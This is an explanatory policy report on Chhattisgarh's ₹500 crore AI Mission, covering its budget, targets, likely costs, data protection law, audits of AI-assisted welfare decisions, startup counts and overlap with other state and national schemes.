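Finance Minister Choudhary said in his budget speech that the AI Mission would train young people, encourage AI startups and spread the use of AI in government, farming, healthcare and industry, according to Rediff's *Chhattisgarh Budget*. Rediff's report includes no targets for labs, trainees or startups.

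Choudhary promised each of his five missions "at least" ₹100 crore a year for five years. In August, the cabinet approved exactly that minimum for AI, ₹500 crore in total. Officials probably started with this sum and chose targets to fit it, rather than calculating it from the cost of the labs and courses. Choudhary had named the sum more than five months before the cabinet approved the targets, and he promised the same minimum for tourism and sport.

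It is not clear how much the assembly voted for the Mission's first year. *Chhattisgarh FM O.P. Choudhary presents Budget for year 2026-27* (2026), from the public broadcaster's News On AIR, describes the ₹100 crore a year as "proposed". PRS Legislative Research lists several new schemes with their allocations for 2026-27 but does not mention the AI Mission. The Mission's own line in the budget papers would be needed to confirm the ₹100 crore that the minister promised for 2026-27.

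That promise is small compared with other items in the same budget. The state set aside ₹100 crore to subsidise electric vehicle purchases and ₹5,500 crore for free electricity for farm pumps, or about ₹100 crore a week. It also allocated ₹750 crore for capital subsidies to help companies build and equip plants, according to The Statesman's *FM O.P. Choudhary unveils ₹1.72 lakh crore Sankalp Budget*. That one-year allocation is one and a half times the Mission's five-year outlay.

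### How much of its budgets the state spends

The expected 38% shortfall in capital outlay for 2025-26 was unusually large, up from 10% the year before. The table compares the two years using PRS Legislative Research's figures, in crores of rupees. The 2025-26 figures are revised estimates.

| | 2024-25 budget | 2024-25 actual | Change | 2025-26 budget | 2025-26 revised | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
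| Receipts, without borrowing | 1,26,050 | 1,20,319 | −5% | 1,41,100 | 1,29,600 | −8% |
| Spending, without debt repayment | 1,47,440 | 1,45,766 | −1% | 1,65,000 | 1,56,000 | −5% |
| Day-to-day spending | 1,24,840 | 1,25,390 | +0.4% | 1,38,196 | 1,39,500 | +1% |
| Capital outlay | 22,300 | 20,055 | −10% | 26,341 | 16,300 | −38% |
| Education, sport, arts and culture | 25,340 | 21,908 | −14% | 26,730 | 22,003 | −18% |
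| Agriculture and allied activities | 23,357 | 26,905 | +15% | 26,754 | 36,011 | +35% |

Slow construction may explain some of this, but the state was also short of money. In 2025-26 it expected to collect ₹11,500 crore less than planned, mostly because its own taxes brought in 16% less. Capital outlay, which pays for building projects, fell by just over ₹10,000 crore. Total spending fell by only ₹9,000 crore because day-to-day spending went up.

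The government has little room to cut elsewhere. Salaries, pensions and interest take 40% of its expected revenue in 2026-27. Another 17% goes to a payment scheme for farmers, a cash transfer scheme and power subsidies. When revenue falls short, new buildings and equipment are the easiest to postpone.

Funding for training is less secure than the steady total for day-to-day spending suggests. Most of the education budget pays for running schools, yet spending on education, sport and culture was well below budget in both years. Overspending on farming and welfare kept this shortfall from showing in the total. The Mission's courses, like its labs, could therefore fall behind schedule, particularly if the courses depend on colleges that are short of staff or money.

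If the Mission's spending fell short by the same proportions as education and capital outlay did in 2025-26, it would spend about ₹310 crore to ₹410 crore over five years. This range is rough because a small programme that the chief minister favours may escape the kind of cuts made to roads and water pipes. The 2026-27 budget optimistically assumes that receipts will rise by 10% and capital outlay by 63%, so the state may have to cut its plans again in the Mission's first year.

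## The plan presented in July 2026

The February budget funded the Mission but did not set out its design. Officials presented a design in Nava Raipur on 1 July 2026, when Chief Minister Sai reviewed the work of the state's electronics and IT department. Patrika's *Employment Through Ai In Chhattisgarh* (2026) lists five "pillars" from their vision document: AI skills, innovation and startups, awareness and outreach, safe and responsible AI, and AI in government. The stated aim was to make Chhattisgarh a leading state in AI, where every resident could learn about the technology in their own language.

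The document was one department's proposal, and the cabinet did not approve the Mission until five weeks later. Officials intended to provide the school clubs and seed grants in the July plan, but the Mission's guidelines could still change or drop them. Ministers had some introduction to the subject before they voted. Oneindia's *Chhattisgarh Cabinet Reflection Camp At IIM Raipur* (2026) reports that they began a two-day training camp at the Indian Institute of Management in Raipur on 4 July, with AI and digital governance on the programme.

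### Skills, startups and awareness

The skills pillar covers students and government employees. Schools are to get awareness programmes, AI and robotics clubs, and hackathons. Colleges are to offer AI certificates and grants for student projects. Industrial training institutes are to get AI labs, and universities are to host centres of excellence.

These items differ greatly in cost and difficulty. A school club can manage with a few computers, but it needs a teacher who understands the subject, and the plan has no separate item for training teachers. Teachers at government schools and colleges are state employees, so the training for government staff may cover them. Patrika reports that Google for Education began training college teachers in Raipur in November. The certificates will be worth little to employers unless someone other than the course provider sets the examination.

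Under the innovation pillar, officials listed AI data labs, centres of excellence, datasets, research projects, cloud computing, seed funding, and partnerships between companies and universities. The state's startup policy and the national programme already provide seed funding and cheap computing. Datasets are the most distinctive item, because only the state can supply many of its land, crop, forest and mining records. A local startup with access to good state data would have an advantage over a larger competitor in Bengaluru.

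The plan's skills and innovation pillars also overlap, which could make results harder to count. Centres of excellence appear under both. The skills pillar includes "AI labs" in training institutes and the innovation pillar includes "AI data labs", so one room could count towards two targets.

At a press briefing later that month, IT secretary Ankit Anand called AI a departmental priority and again mentioned the labs and centres, according to The Hitavada's *CG emerging as a leading State in technology-driven devpt* (2026), published on 24 July. He also described proposed "Centres of Entrepreneurship" for AI, smart cities, smart agriculture, and medical technology that uses forest and medicinal products. It is unclear whether these are extra institutions or another name for some of the centres of excellence.

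Awareness and outreach is the least detailed pillar. Patrika lists no measures for it, although the school awareness programmes would fit. So far the plan has little for adults who are neither students nor government employees, though they will make up most users of the state's AI services. They would need to know when a department is using AI on their application and what to do if the result is wrong.

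### AI in government

Each department is to have its own AI roadmap and a nodal officer, an official responsible for AI who deals with other departments. Departments are also to run pilot projects and develop decision-support systems, which analyse records and give officials a forecast, ranking or recommendation. The officials still make the decision. For example, an education department could use one to list pupils who seem likely to drop out, so that teachers can visit their families.

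The nodal officers may matter more than the software, because a department that cannot describe its problem precisely will probably buy whatever a supplier offers. But if the job goes to a busy official with no budget or technical staff, the roadmap may go unused. A new state fellowship could help. The Hitavada reports that it will train 50 residents of Chhattisgarh at the International Institute of Information Technology in Naya Raipur and give them experience inside departments. That is more than one fellow for each of the 35 departments that offer services on Seva Setu, the state's main public service portal.

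Seva Setu, the portal residents use to apply for government services, is the obvious place to add AI. Sai launched an upgraded version on 29 April 2026, and by July it offered 564 services. A year earlier, the state had 85 online services and planned to add 250 more, according to Indian Masterminds' *CM Vishnu Deo Sai Stresses Digital Expansion in Bastar and Surguja*. Growth that fast suggests some of the increase came from connecting departments' existing websites to the portal.

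The IT department counts more than 85 lakh applications in two and a half years, of which departments had resolved over 78 lakh. "Resolved" presumably includes refusals, so the figures do not show how many people received what they asked for. The total averages about 34 lakh applications a year, or 9,300 a day. At that rate, an AI system that screened every application and caused even 1% to be wrongly refused would affect about 34,000 applications a year.

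An AI service would often need records from several departments. Anand described a system called Digital Dwaar that lets departments exchange data in a secure, standard form. Applicants would not have to submit the same certificate repeatedly, but a mistake in one department's records could affect decisions in several others.

The plan also includes Bhashini, the central government's platform for translating text and speech between Indian languages. A resident could ask a question aloud, and the software would convert the speech to text, translate it into Hindi for the service, translate the answer back and read it out. This could greatly help people who cannot read. But each step can introduce an error, and a wrong date or income figure could change whether an applicant qualifies.

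Bhashini's value in Chhattisgarh will depend on how well it handles local languages. Many residents speak Chhattisgarhi, and Gondi and Halbi are common in Bastar. None of the three is one of the 22 languages in the Eighth Schedule of India's constitution, which usually get priority in national language projects. A service that works well in Hindi but badly in Gondi would miss many of the people who most need help with government forms. The state could reduce this risk by paying for recordings and translations in these languages, which would also give its new data labs useful work.

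### Mobile and broadband gaps

The July review also covered rural connectivity. Officials said the state had put up about 1,000 mobile towers in two and a half years with money from Digital Bharat Nidhi, a central fund for telecoms in underserved areas. Three weeks later, Anand put the number at 1,273 since January 2024. The two periods are almost the same, so the first figure is either a loose estimate or leaves out some schemes.

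The state has approval for another 577 towers. It had allotted land for 406 of them by 1 July and hoped to settle the other 171 cases within a month. With the 1,273 already working, that would make 1,850 towers. In July 2025 Sai set a target of 5,000, with a focus on Bastar and Surguja. If that target covers the same kind of tower, 1,850 would be less than 40% of it.

For fixed broadband, the state relies on the third phase of BharatNet, the central government's programme to bring fibre to villages. The central government has approved ₹3,928 crore for it in Chhattisgarh, far more than the state plans to spend on AI. The project is to connect 4,114 gram panchayats (village councils) in rings, where data can travel in either direction, so a single cut cable does not disconnect every village beyond it. This design suits forest areas where repairs take a long time. The project also includes fibre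 connections to rural homes.

Even with good coverage, some people will apply through a relative, an official or a paid operator because they do not own a smartphone or feel able to use the portal alone. The designers of an AI service should plan for this, because a refusal message may go to the operator's phone and never reach the applicant.

### The promised AI policy

Sai said at the review that safe, reliable and responsible AI would have the highest priority. Officials promised a state AI policy that would cover data security, privacy and regular technical audits and follow the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, India's national privacy law. Patrika gives no date for the policy. A new State Data Governance Committee first met on 27 November to discuss data sharing and the Act, according to Apna Chhattisgarh.

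Parliament passed the Act in 2023, but most of its duties do not begin until mid-May 2027, eighteen months after the central government issued the detailed rules. An AI service that opens before then will not be bound by those duties until they begin. The constitutional right to privacy, which the Supreme Court recognised in 2017, already applies to state governments.

The Act covers any body that decides why and how to process digital personal data, including a state department. The need for consent will rarely prevent a department from using AI on applications. India Code's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023) allows the state to use a person's data to provide a benefit, service, certificate or licence if that person has already consented to its use for any of these. The state can also use data from government databases that the central government has listed for this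 purpose. In the Act's example, a pregnant woman joins a maternity scheme, and the government may then use her details to check whether she qualifies for other benefits.

The department still has duties when it uses data in this way. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) set the standards. It must:

- use only the data it needs, and keep the data only as long as it needs them or another law requires;
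- make reasonable efforts to keep the data complete, accurate and consistent;
- tell the person about the use of her data, and give her a contact who can answer questions and a way to exercise her rights;
- protect the data with measures such as encryption, access controls, activity logs and backups;
- tell affected people and the national Data Protection Board about a breach without delay, and send the Board a fuller report within 72 hours.

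The Act has a stronger accuracy rule for data likely to affect a decision about someone, requiring the department to "ensure" that such data are complete, accurate and consistent. The department also remains responsible when a contractor runs the system, so it cannot avoid a complaint by blaming the supplier.

School AI clubs would raise a separate issue because the Act treats anyone under 18 as a child, and an organisation must generally get verifiable consent from a parent before using a child's data. Schools have an exemption when they monitor pupils for education or safety, but a company that gives pupils accounts on an AI tool may not be able to rely on that exemption.

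State bodies also have important exemptions. They need not erase data when a person asks or when they no longer need it. According to the text of the Act on DPDP Wiki, they must normally correct data on request only if they use it for a decision that affects the person. A pension applicant would seem to have this right. But the Act ties rights of access and correction to earlier consent, so a person whose details came from a listed government database may not be able to use these rights. DeepStrat's *India's Privacy Bill (DPDP, 2023)* made a similar objection before the bill became law. It found that people had no right to ask how an organisation had used their data in eight of the nine situations where the bill allowed use without ordinary consent.

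The central government can exempt some state bodies almost completely, on grounds such as national security and public order. *Government Exemptions and the Balance between Privacy and State Interests* (2026), an analysis by the Indian law firm ELP, calls the result a "regulatory vacuum". A welfare department is unlikely to qualify, but a police unit using AI might.

The state's promise to follow the Act therefore adds little, since its departments will have to follow it anyway. The promise of regular audits could add much more. The rules require a yearly audit only from a "significant data fiduciary", an organisation that the central government designates, for instance because it handles a lot of sensitive data. Most state departments may never receive that label. The required audit also checks compliance with privacy law, so it could miss a system that handles data lawfully but recommends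 the wrong decision.

India's national AI governance guidelines, which the IT ministry published in November 2025, address more of these issues. They advise against a separate AI law for now and rely on existing laws and voluntary measures. Their principles include human oversight, fairness, accountability and systems that people can understand. They also recommend complaint channels and a national database of incidents in which AI causes harm.

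The July promises are narrower and mostly concern data. Patrika's summary of the safety pillar does not mention fairness between groups, explanations or appeals. The state is more definite about audits than the guidelines, which ask organisations to adopt safeguards voluntarily. A good state policy would make audits, explanations and appeals compulsory for every department that uses AI in decisions about individuals. The cabinet could order this without waiting for a new law.

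The policy will also need to define who does what inside each department, and Gujarat offers one model. Prokerala's *Gujarat sets up agriculture data panel to strengthen security of farmers' information* (2026) reports that the state set up a data committee in its agriculture department in July 2026. Its members include the department's data officer, security chief and legal officer. The department will sort its datasets into five classes, from open to a "negative list". Chhattisgarh would need a similar classification before giving startups access to state data.

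### An example: screening pension applications

Suppose a widow in a Bastar village applies through Seva Setu for a pension that the state gives only to poor households. An AI system checks her application against ration card, land and death records. It mistakes her for a landowner with the same name in another village and recommends refusal. A busy officer accepts the recommendation.

A security audit would not find this mistake, which can occur even when the server is safe, the data is encrypted and every login is correct. To find it, auditors would have to take a random sample of applications, including both approvals and refusals, and ask experienced staff to decide them again from the original documents without seeing the system's recommendations. Reviewing only complaints would miss applicants who gave up.

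Suppose the auditors recheck 10,000 applications and find that 8,000 of the applicants qualify. The system recommended refusal for 400 of these 8,000, and for 1,600 of the 2,000 who do not qualify. It was right in 9,200 cases, so the supplier could truthfully advertise 92% accuracy. Yet one in five of its recommended refusals was wrong. The errors could also fall unevenly, as in this invented breakdown of the applicants who qualify:

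| Applicants who qualify | Number | Wrongly recommended for refusal | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled Tribes | 3,000 | 300 | 10% |
| Others | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| All | 8,000 | 400 | 5% |

The average error rate is 5%, but the rate for tribal applicants is five times as high. This could happen if clerks spelled tribal names inconsistently in older records, so that the system often matched the wrong people. Auditors should also compare error rates between women and men, between districts, and between people who applied through a translation service and those who did not.

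They should also examine what officers do with the recommendations. An officer may accept 99 out of 100 because the system is good, so a better test is how many of its 400 wrongful refusals the officers caught. If they caught almost none, the software is in effect making the decisions. Officers may then need more time for each case, or the department could let the system recommend only approvals and leave every possible refusal to a person.

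The department would have to arrange much of this before it bought the system. Its contract should give auditors access to the software, the test results and the record of each recommendation. It should also require a new test whenever the supplier changes the model, because an earlier audit may reveal little about the new version. The national rules require organisations to keep certain logs for at least one year, but the state should keep them longer because an appeal could easily take more than a year.

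An audit finds patterns, but the widow needs her own case reopened. She would first have to learn that AI played a part and why the department refused her. The reason should be specific enough for her to dispute, such as "Our records show that you own land in another village" rather than "Not eligible." The notice should reach her directly, in a language she understands, and an official should be able to explain it in person.

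Her appeal should go to an officer who did not make the first decision and can judge the documents afresh. That officer needs the power to have the land record or the false match corrected. Otherwise, the same error could block her next application for a ration card or a housing grant. If she wins, the department should pay the pension from the date she first qualified. If the state screens people who already receive a pension, it should keep paying them until their appeals end.

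The data protection law would give her only part of this. Once the law's main duties take effect, a department will have up to 90 days to answer a complaint about her data. She could then go to the Data Protection Board, which has six months to complete an inquiry and can extend it by three months at a time, so the process could take nine months or more. The Board would rule on how the department handled her data, not on her right to a pension, and any fine would go to the central government.

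The Board is not working yet. The IT ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members on 6 May 2026 but had not completed the appointments by 14 November, according to *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (Hindustan Times, 2026). *India's Data Protection Board* (Chaudhary, 2026) noted in August that courts were already referring people to it. The widow could also petition the High Court, but few people applying for a small pension can afford a lawyer.

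Outsiders may find it harder to check such decisions because the central government has changed the Right to Information Act, which lets people request official records. The amended law bars the release of personal information about public officials even when it would serve a larger public interest, according to Scroll's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025*. Journalists and local groups may therefore struggle to trace who approved a series of wrongful refusals. The state could still publish each system's error rates, the number of appeals and the share that succeeded, since none of these figures would identify anyone.

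## The cabinet decision of 5 August 2026

Five weeks after the July review, the cabinet approved the Mission with a total of ₹500 crore, a five-year term and six numerical targets. Deputy Chief Minister Sao listed them for reporters after the meeting. Outlook Business and the news agency IANS give the same figures in *Chhattisgarh Cabinet Approves Rs 500 Cr AI Mission, BEML Plant*.

| Approved target | What remains open |
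|---|---|
| 100 AI data labs | New rooms or upgrades, where, and who pays the teachers |
| Five centres of excellence | Fields, host institutions and running costs |
| Support for more than 300 AI startups | Who qualifies, and for money, computing time or advice |
| AI training for 6 lakh students | School or college, length of course, any test |
| AI training for 1.5 lakh government employees | Which grades, and whether contract staff count |
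| More than 50 AI-based services | For residents or for officials, pilots or finished systems |

The two training targets total 7.5 lakh people, about one in 40 residents. If the labs were spread evenly across the state's 33 districts, each district would have three.

Patrika's Hindi report *Chhattisgarh Cabinet Meeting* (2026), published the same afternoon, gives the fullest account of the meeting. It matches the English reports so closely that all of them probably draw on one government statement. CSIS's *States Weekly* (2026), a Washington think tank's digest of Indian state policy, lists a "Cabinet Decision" document among its sources, so an official text exists. A detailed government order with costs and rules does not appear to be public.

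English reports say the Mission is to make Chhattisgarh a "responsive" digital state, but the Hindi reports use *uttardayi*, which usually means responsible or accountable. An accountable office must justify its replies as well as give them quickly. Officials had promised responsible AI in July, so the Hindi word is probably closer to what they meant.

The reports also differ on what the target of 50 systems covers. Outlook Business describes them as "AI-enabled public services", but Patrika and IANS say they are meant to make the government's own work run more smoothly. Software that drafts letters for clerks would do that, though few residents would call it a public service. Such tools are easier to build than a service that handles pension applications, so the state could reach 50 much sooner if it counts them.

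### What ministers left open

Ministers were more specific about other business that day. Patrika reports that they decided which department would approve works under the village roads scheme and agreed to form a high-level committee to review progress. They also accepted a ₹15 crore grant from the Asian Development Bank to help implement the state's long-term development plan, and Sao gave its dates as 1 December 2026 to 30 November 2029. The reports of his remarks give no start date for the AI Mission, which is 33 times as large as the grant.

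The Mission's five years will end in August 2031 if they began with the decision, or in March 2031 if they follow financial years starting with 2026-27. The lack of published yearly milestones matters more than this difference. Without them, the state could open five labs by 2029 and still say the Mission was on schedule.

"Support" for a startup is equally open to interpretation and could mean anything from a ₹10 lakh grant to an afternoon with a mentor. The state might also count help applying for national GPU time, which would cost it very little and could be worth more to some firms than cash.

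The word "trained" is the most open to interpretation, and the planned capacity of the national data labs gives an idea of how much. NIELIT plans to train 400 people per lab over three years, or about 133 a year. At that pace, 100 labs open for the full five years would train roughly 67,000 people, 11% of the six lakh students in the target. To reach the target, each lab would have to train 1,200 a year, nine times NIELIT's plan. Most students will therefore have to learn in ordinary classrooms or online.

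The cost supports the same conclusion. NIELIT's labs cost about ₹17,000 per trainee. Training 7.5 lakh people at that rate would cost almost ₹1,300 crore, more than two and a half times the Mission's entire outlay. Even if the state spent the whole outlay on training, it would have only ₹6,667 per person.

Most of the training must therefore be much shorter than a NIELIT course, perhaps a few days in a classroom with a test at the end, or an hour of video. An hour may be enough to teach a student what a chatbot is, but a pension officer needs practice on real cases to notice when software has matched an applicant to the wrong land record. The state could prevent much of the confusion by setting a minimum number of hours and requiring an exam that someone other than the training company marks. It should also count people rather than attendances, since one student who attends three workshops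 could otherwise be counted as three.

### Testing the targets against ₹500 crore

The mission's funding averages ₹100 crore a year, which is about 0.06% of the state's total budget for 2026-27 and 0.07% of the ₹1,45,000 crore that PRS Legislative Research lists for day-to-day spending.

The outlay is about 4.8% of the IndiaAI Mission's, which is generous for a state with a little over 2% of India's population. Chhattisgarh plans to spend ₹166 per resident, more than double the central government's figure of about ₹74 per Indian. Nearly half of the national outlay is for computing that Chhattisgarh's firms and colleges can also use, so the state can spend most of its own money on people and services.

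Whether the money covers the targets depends on what each item costs. The split below is only an illustration, based on assumed unit costs and the lowest quantities that would meet each target.

| Item | Quantity | Assumed cost each | Total (₹ crore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 7.5 lakh people | ₹1,500 | 112.5 |
| AI data labs | 100 | ₹1 crore | 100 |
| Centres of excellence | 5 | ₹20 crore | 100 |
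| Startups | 300 | ₹25 lakh | 75 |
| AI-based services | 50 | ₹2 crore | 100 |
| Total | | | 487.5 |

Meeting the targets at these prices would leave ₹12.5 crore, or 2.5% of the outlay. The national programme reserves only 1% for overheads and contingency, so this might be enough for administration, but it would not cover a serious overrun.

Published prices exist for three of the five items. The 100 labs would cost ₹69 crore at the maximum the central government offers for a NIELIT lab. Kerala's two AI centres cost ₹20 crore each, which matches the assumption. NDTV also reports a ₹10 lakh limit on the state's seed grants, and at that limit 300 startups would cost ₹30 crore instead of ₹75 crore. These changes reduce the total to about ₹411.5 crore, leaving ₹88.5 crore of the ₹500 crore spare.

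This is probably too optimistic about the labs, because the NIELIT price covers only three years. At the same yearly rate, 100 labs would cost ₹115 crore over five years. The true figure should be lower because most of the computers are a one-time purchase, though teachers and electricity cost money every year. Labs that open late in the Mission will also need funding after it ends.

The services are the hardest item to price. A chatbot that answers questions about school admissions might cost far less than ₹2 crore, while a system that reads land records in several scripts and languages might cost far more. Each service also needs maintenance, which the split does not include. If a year's upkeep for a service costs a fifth of the cost of building it, which is again an assumption, 50 finished services would need ₹20 crore a year, a fifth of the Mission's average annual budget.

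Inflation will also reduce what the money buys. If the state spends ₹100 crore a year and prices rise at the central bank's target of 4% a year, the last instalment will buy about as much as ₹85 crore buys in the first year.

The next table shows how the illustrative split changes if one cost doubles and the others stay the same. The last column assumes that the state first spends the spare ₹12.5 crore, then cuts only the target whose cost has risen.

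| Cost that doubles | New cost each | Overrun (₹ crore) | What the state could still afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | ₹3,000 | 100 | 4.17 lakh people instead of 7.5 lakh |
| AI data labs | ₹2 crore | 87.5 | 56 labs instead of 100 |
| Centres of excellence | ₹40 crore | 87.5 | 2 centres instead of 5 |
| Startups | ₹50 lakh | 62.5 | 175 startups instead of 300 |
| AI-based services | ₹4 crore | 87.5 | 28 services instead of 50 |

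A government that has announced its targets publicly is unlikely to cut them openly. It is more likely to keep the targets and provide less for each person or firm, and training is the easiest place to do that. If the labs cost twice as much as planned, the state could still meet all six targets, including 7.5 lakh people trained, by cutting training spending from ₹1,500 to ₹333 a head. A class of 40 would then get ₹13,300 instead of ₹60,000, perhaps enough for a couple of days with a teacher rather than a fortnight.

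Startup support could shrink in the same way. If officials replaced the ₹25 lakh grants (about $26,300 each) with free advice, they would save most of ₹75 crore and could still report 300 supported firms. Labs and centres are harder to dilute because anyone who visits can see whether they are empty.

The published prices leave ₹88.5 crore spare. That would cover a doubling of the lab price or the seed grant, but not a doubling of the price of training, centres or services.

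All of this assumes that the state spends the full ₹500 crore. Its recent spending record suggested that it would spend about ₹310 crore to ₹410 crore. At the published prices, ₹410 crore would almost cover the targets, with nothing for administration. With ₹310 crore, the state would be about ₹100 crore short even at those prices, which is as much as the split allows for all 50 services.

### How many startups are there to support?

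Chhattisgarh had 2,245 recognised startups on 31 December 2025, according to a reply to the Lok Sabha (2026), the lower house of parliament. That was 509 (29%) more than at the end of 2024, when it had 1,736, according to an earlier reply published by the Parliament of India. The Mission's target of 300 startups is about 13% of the 2025 total.

The target looks much easier to meet on these counts than on the state's own forecast. At the forecast rate of around 100 new startups a year, 60% would have to work on AI to supply 300 new firms in five years, compared with 12% at 509 a year. The state's forecast may cover only firms that join a state scheme, while the central figures cover every firm in Chhattisgarh that the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade has recognised.

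According to Onmanorama (2026), a company needs that recognition to be called a startup under the central rules. If the Mission adopts the same test, anyone can check its count against the central register. But two students with a working prototype and no company would not qualify, though the July plan's grants for student projects could help them.

The central register is not enough to determine which startups are AI startups. According to an October 2025 Hindi background note from PIB, the central government's press office, about 89% of India's new startups from the previous year used AI in their products or services. If the same share held in Chhattisgarh, about 450 of the 509 firms recognised in 2025 would qualify as AI startups. At that rate, the state would gain 300 new ones in about eight months even if it took no action.

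A stricter test would count only firms whose product could not work without AI. It would exclude a food company that uses a chatbot to answer customers, but include a firm whose software grades grain from photographs. The state would also need to publish how many such firms it had in August 2026. According to The Hitavada, the number of AI startups was already rising fast in April, when they were attracting more investment than any other kind of startup. Without that August figure, growth that was already under way could easily be credited to the Mission.

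Chhattisgarh still has few startups for its population. India had more than 2.23 lakh startups by 31 March 2026, according to Onmanorama. The state's total three months earlier was about 1% of that, roughly half its share of the national population. Its startups are also concentrated in a few districts. At the end of 2024, Durg district, which includes the steel city of Bhilai, had 294 recognised startups, while neighbouring Bemetara had six. If the Mission accepts only the strongest applications, most of its support will probably go to Raipur and Durg.

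Some supported firms will fail. PIB listed 64 recognised startups in Chhattisgarh as closed by 11 November 2025, about 3% of the year-end total. The real number is probably higher, because the list includes only companies that had dissolved or been struck off the register, and a firm can stop trading long before either happens. The figure is also low because many of the state's recognised startups are young, and more than a fifth gained recognition in 2025.

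### The single nodal agency system

At the same meeting, the cabinet adopted the State Single Nodal Agency model, which gives each state-funded scheme one account instead of many local ones.

Under the older system, the treasury releases an instalment to a department, which sends it to agencies and district offices. The money can remain unspent in a district account for months while the office looks for a contractor, and the finance department cannot easily move it to an office that is ready to use it.

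The central finance ministry changed this for shared schemes with a memorandum of 23 March 2021, according to the Controller General of Accounts' *Roll Out*, a page from the central government's accounting office. A procedure from the Telangana Treasury, which handles payments in another Indian state, sets out the steps:

1. The central ministry has the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, credit its share to the state government's account.
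2. The state adds its own share and transfers both to the bank account of the scheme's single nodal agency.
3. The money stays in that account and does not pass down to lower agencies.

Chhattisgarh's version covers schemes with no central share, so it does not need the transfer from the central ministry. IANS describes a central "mother account" from which the state will pay beneficiaries and vendors. Apna Chhattisgarh reported in September that the state will make these payments only when needed and monitor them in real time.

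Suppose a polytechnic in Bastar orders computers worth ₹40 lakh for a data lab. Under the older system, it might receive the money months before the supplier delivers. Under the new one, the nodal agency pays the supplier directly, after the polytechnic confirms that the delivered computers work. If the delivery is late, the agency still has the money and can pay for a lab that is ready sooner.

By December 2024, Chhattisgarh was already using a "just in time" payment system for schemes it shares with the central government, Chhattisgarh Top News (2024) reports. The system connects the Reserve Bank's payment network to the state's own finance software.

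No public source confirms that the Mission uses the single nodal agency model. The cabinet approved the two as separate items, and reports of the meeting do not connect them. Since the Mission appears to be state-funded, the model should apply unless the finance department makes an exception. If it does apply, the state would have to name an agency and open an account for the Mission.

With a single account, officials could see at any time how much the Mission had spent and whom it had paid. If they published those payments by category every few months, residents could compare the cost of a lab with the cost of training a student. The records could show, for example, that the Mission paid a company to teach 5,000 students, but not whether those students finished the course.

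The model also has a weakness, because a backlog at the single agency that makes every payment can delay every lab. If a hundred colleges each held their own money, one slow office would delay only one lab. Suppliers who wait months for payment may also charge more next time or stop bidding.

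## August to December 2026: the first steps

On 9 September 2026, five weeks after it approved the AI Mission, the cabinet approved the Chief Minister Startup and NIPUN Mission, which also has an outlay of ₹500 crore over five years. It is meant to help young people learn skills that employers want, find work or start companies. NIPUN stands for New Age Industrial Preparedness for Upskilling New Generation Youth, and *nipun* is a Hindi word for "skilled".

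### The Startup and NIPUN Mission

webindia123's *Chhattisgarh* (2026), a report from the news agency ANI, gives the fullest account of the new mission. All 33 districts are to get an Entrepreneurship Development Centre, where advisers help residents work out a business idea, start a company and find customers. At present a founder in a small town may have to travel to Raipur for this kind of help.

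The mission's other main component is a "Job Engine" that starts with employers' hiring needs. A senior official in the industries department gave the example of an industry that needs 500 people with a particular skill. The state would organise training for that skill, match the trainees to the vacancies and help them into formal jobs. The state plans to judge the programme by how many people it trains and how many of them find work.

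That is a better test than the AI Mission's training targets, which count only people trained. But the state has not announced a target for jobs, and ANI's account does not mention any requirement that employers hire the people they asked for. This is riskier in AI work because a company that wants 500 data annotators this year may want far fewer by the time the trainees finish the course.

At the same meeting, the cabinet gave the central government ten acres in Nava Raipur for a National Skill Training Institute. Outlook Business reports that it will cost about ₹200 crore and have room for 1,000 trainees a year on long courses and 3,000 on short ones. The AI Mission has to train an average of 1.5 lakh people a year, more than 37 times as many, with two and a half times the money. National institutes of this type also train instructors for industrial training institutes, so this one could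 eventually supply teachers for the data labs, though the cabinet's announcement does not mention AI courses.

### Labs, centres and startups that could count twice

The two missions have much in common:

| | AI Mission | Startup and NIPUN Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 5 August 2026 | 9 September 2026 |
| Outlay | ₹500 crore over five years | ₹500 crore over five years |
| Labs | 100 AI data labs | 100 emerging technology labs |
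| Centres | 5 centres of excellence | 5 industry excellence centres |
| Startups | More than 300 AI startups | Advice in all 33 districts, no number announced |
| Training | 7.5 lakh students and government employees | Young people, no number announced |
| Public services | More than 50 using AI | None announced |

They probably have separate budgets, since the finance minister listed AI and startups as two missions in February. The AI Mission seems to belong to the electronics and IT department, and the new one to the industries department. If none of the labs and centres in the table overlap, the state will have 200 labs, about six per district, and ten centres.

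None of the published accounts makes clear whether the emerging technology labs are separate from the AI data labs. ANI's report never mentions the AI Mission, but it lists AI and machine learning first among the subjects the emerging technology labs could teach. It also lists data analytics, which the AI data labs are likely to teach too. Other subjects, such as blockchain and virtual reality, are clearly different.

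A lab could also be counted a third time, under the national programme. *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* describes the national labs as meant for smaller cities, which would suit most of Chhattisgarh. Dividing the 543 labs equally among India's 36 states and territories would give the state 15, and dividing them by population would give it 11 or 12. If one went to a polytechnic in Korba, the same room of 30 computers could appear in the national total, the AI Mission's 100 labs and the NIPUN Mission's 100.

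It would be sensible for the two missions to share labs. At the ₹1 crore per lab assumed earlier, sharing all 100 could save up to ₹100 crore, which could be spent on teachers, who are probably harder to find than computers. But the missions might then report 200 labs between them when residents had only 100. The state could prevent this by publishing a list of each lab's address, who paid for it and which targets it counts towards.

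Startups are even easier to count more than once. A startup in Bhilai could take a seed grant under the startup policy, get advice from the Durg district centre and rent national GPUs with the AI Mission's help. All three programmes could then truthfully report supporting it. Most such companies will have a recognition number from the central government, which the state could use to count each company once.

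The centres' similar names add to the confusion. In July, The Hitavada reported the IT secretary's proposal for "Centres of Entrepreneurship", and in September the cabinet approved "Entrepreneurship Development Centres". These are probably different, because each proposed centre has a field, such as AI or smart agriculture, while each approved centre has a district.

The target of 50 AI-based services could overlap with national work too. By late July the IndiaAI Mission had identified 762 possible uses of AI across 62 central ministries. If a ministry builds a good crop disease tool, Chhattisgarh's agriculture department should adopt it rather than pay for its own. The state's Mission could reasonably count the tool as one of its 50 services if the department had adapted it to local crops and languages, but would have a much weaker case for counting a link to a national website.

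### The September publicity article

On 17 September the state's public relations department published an article on the AI Mission by Dhananjay Rathore, one of its joint directors. The Hindi news site Apna Chhattisgarh carried it. Rathore wrote that Chhattisgarh was preparing for a new leap in AI and that the government wanted to use the technology for development, jobs and good governance.

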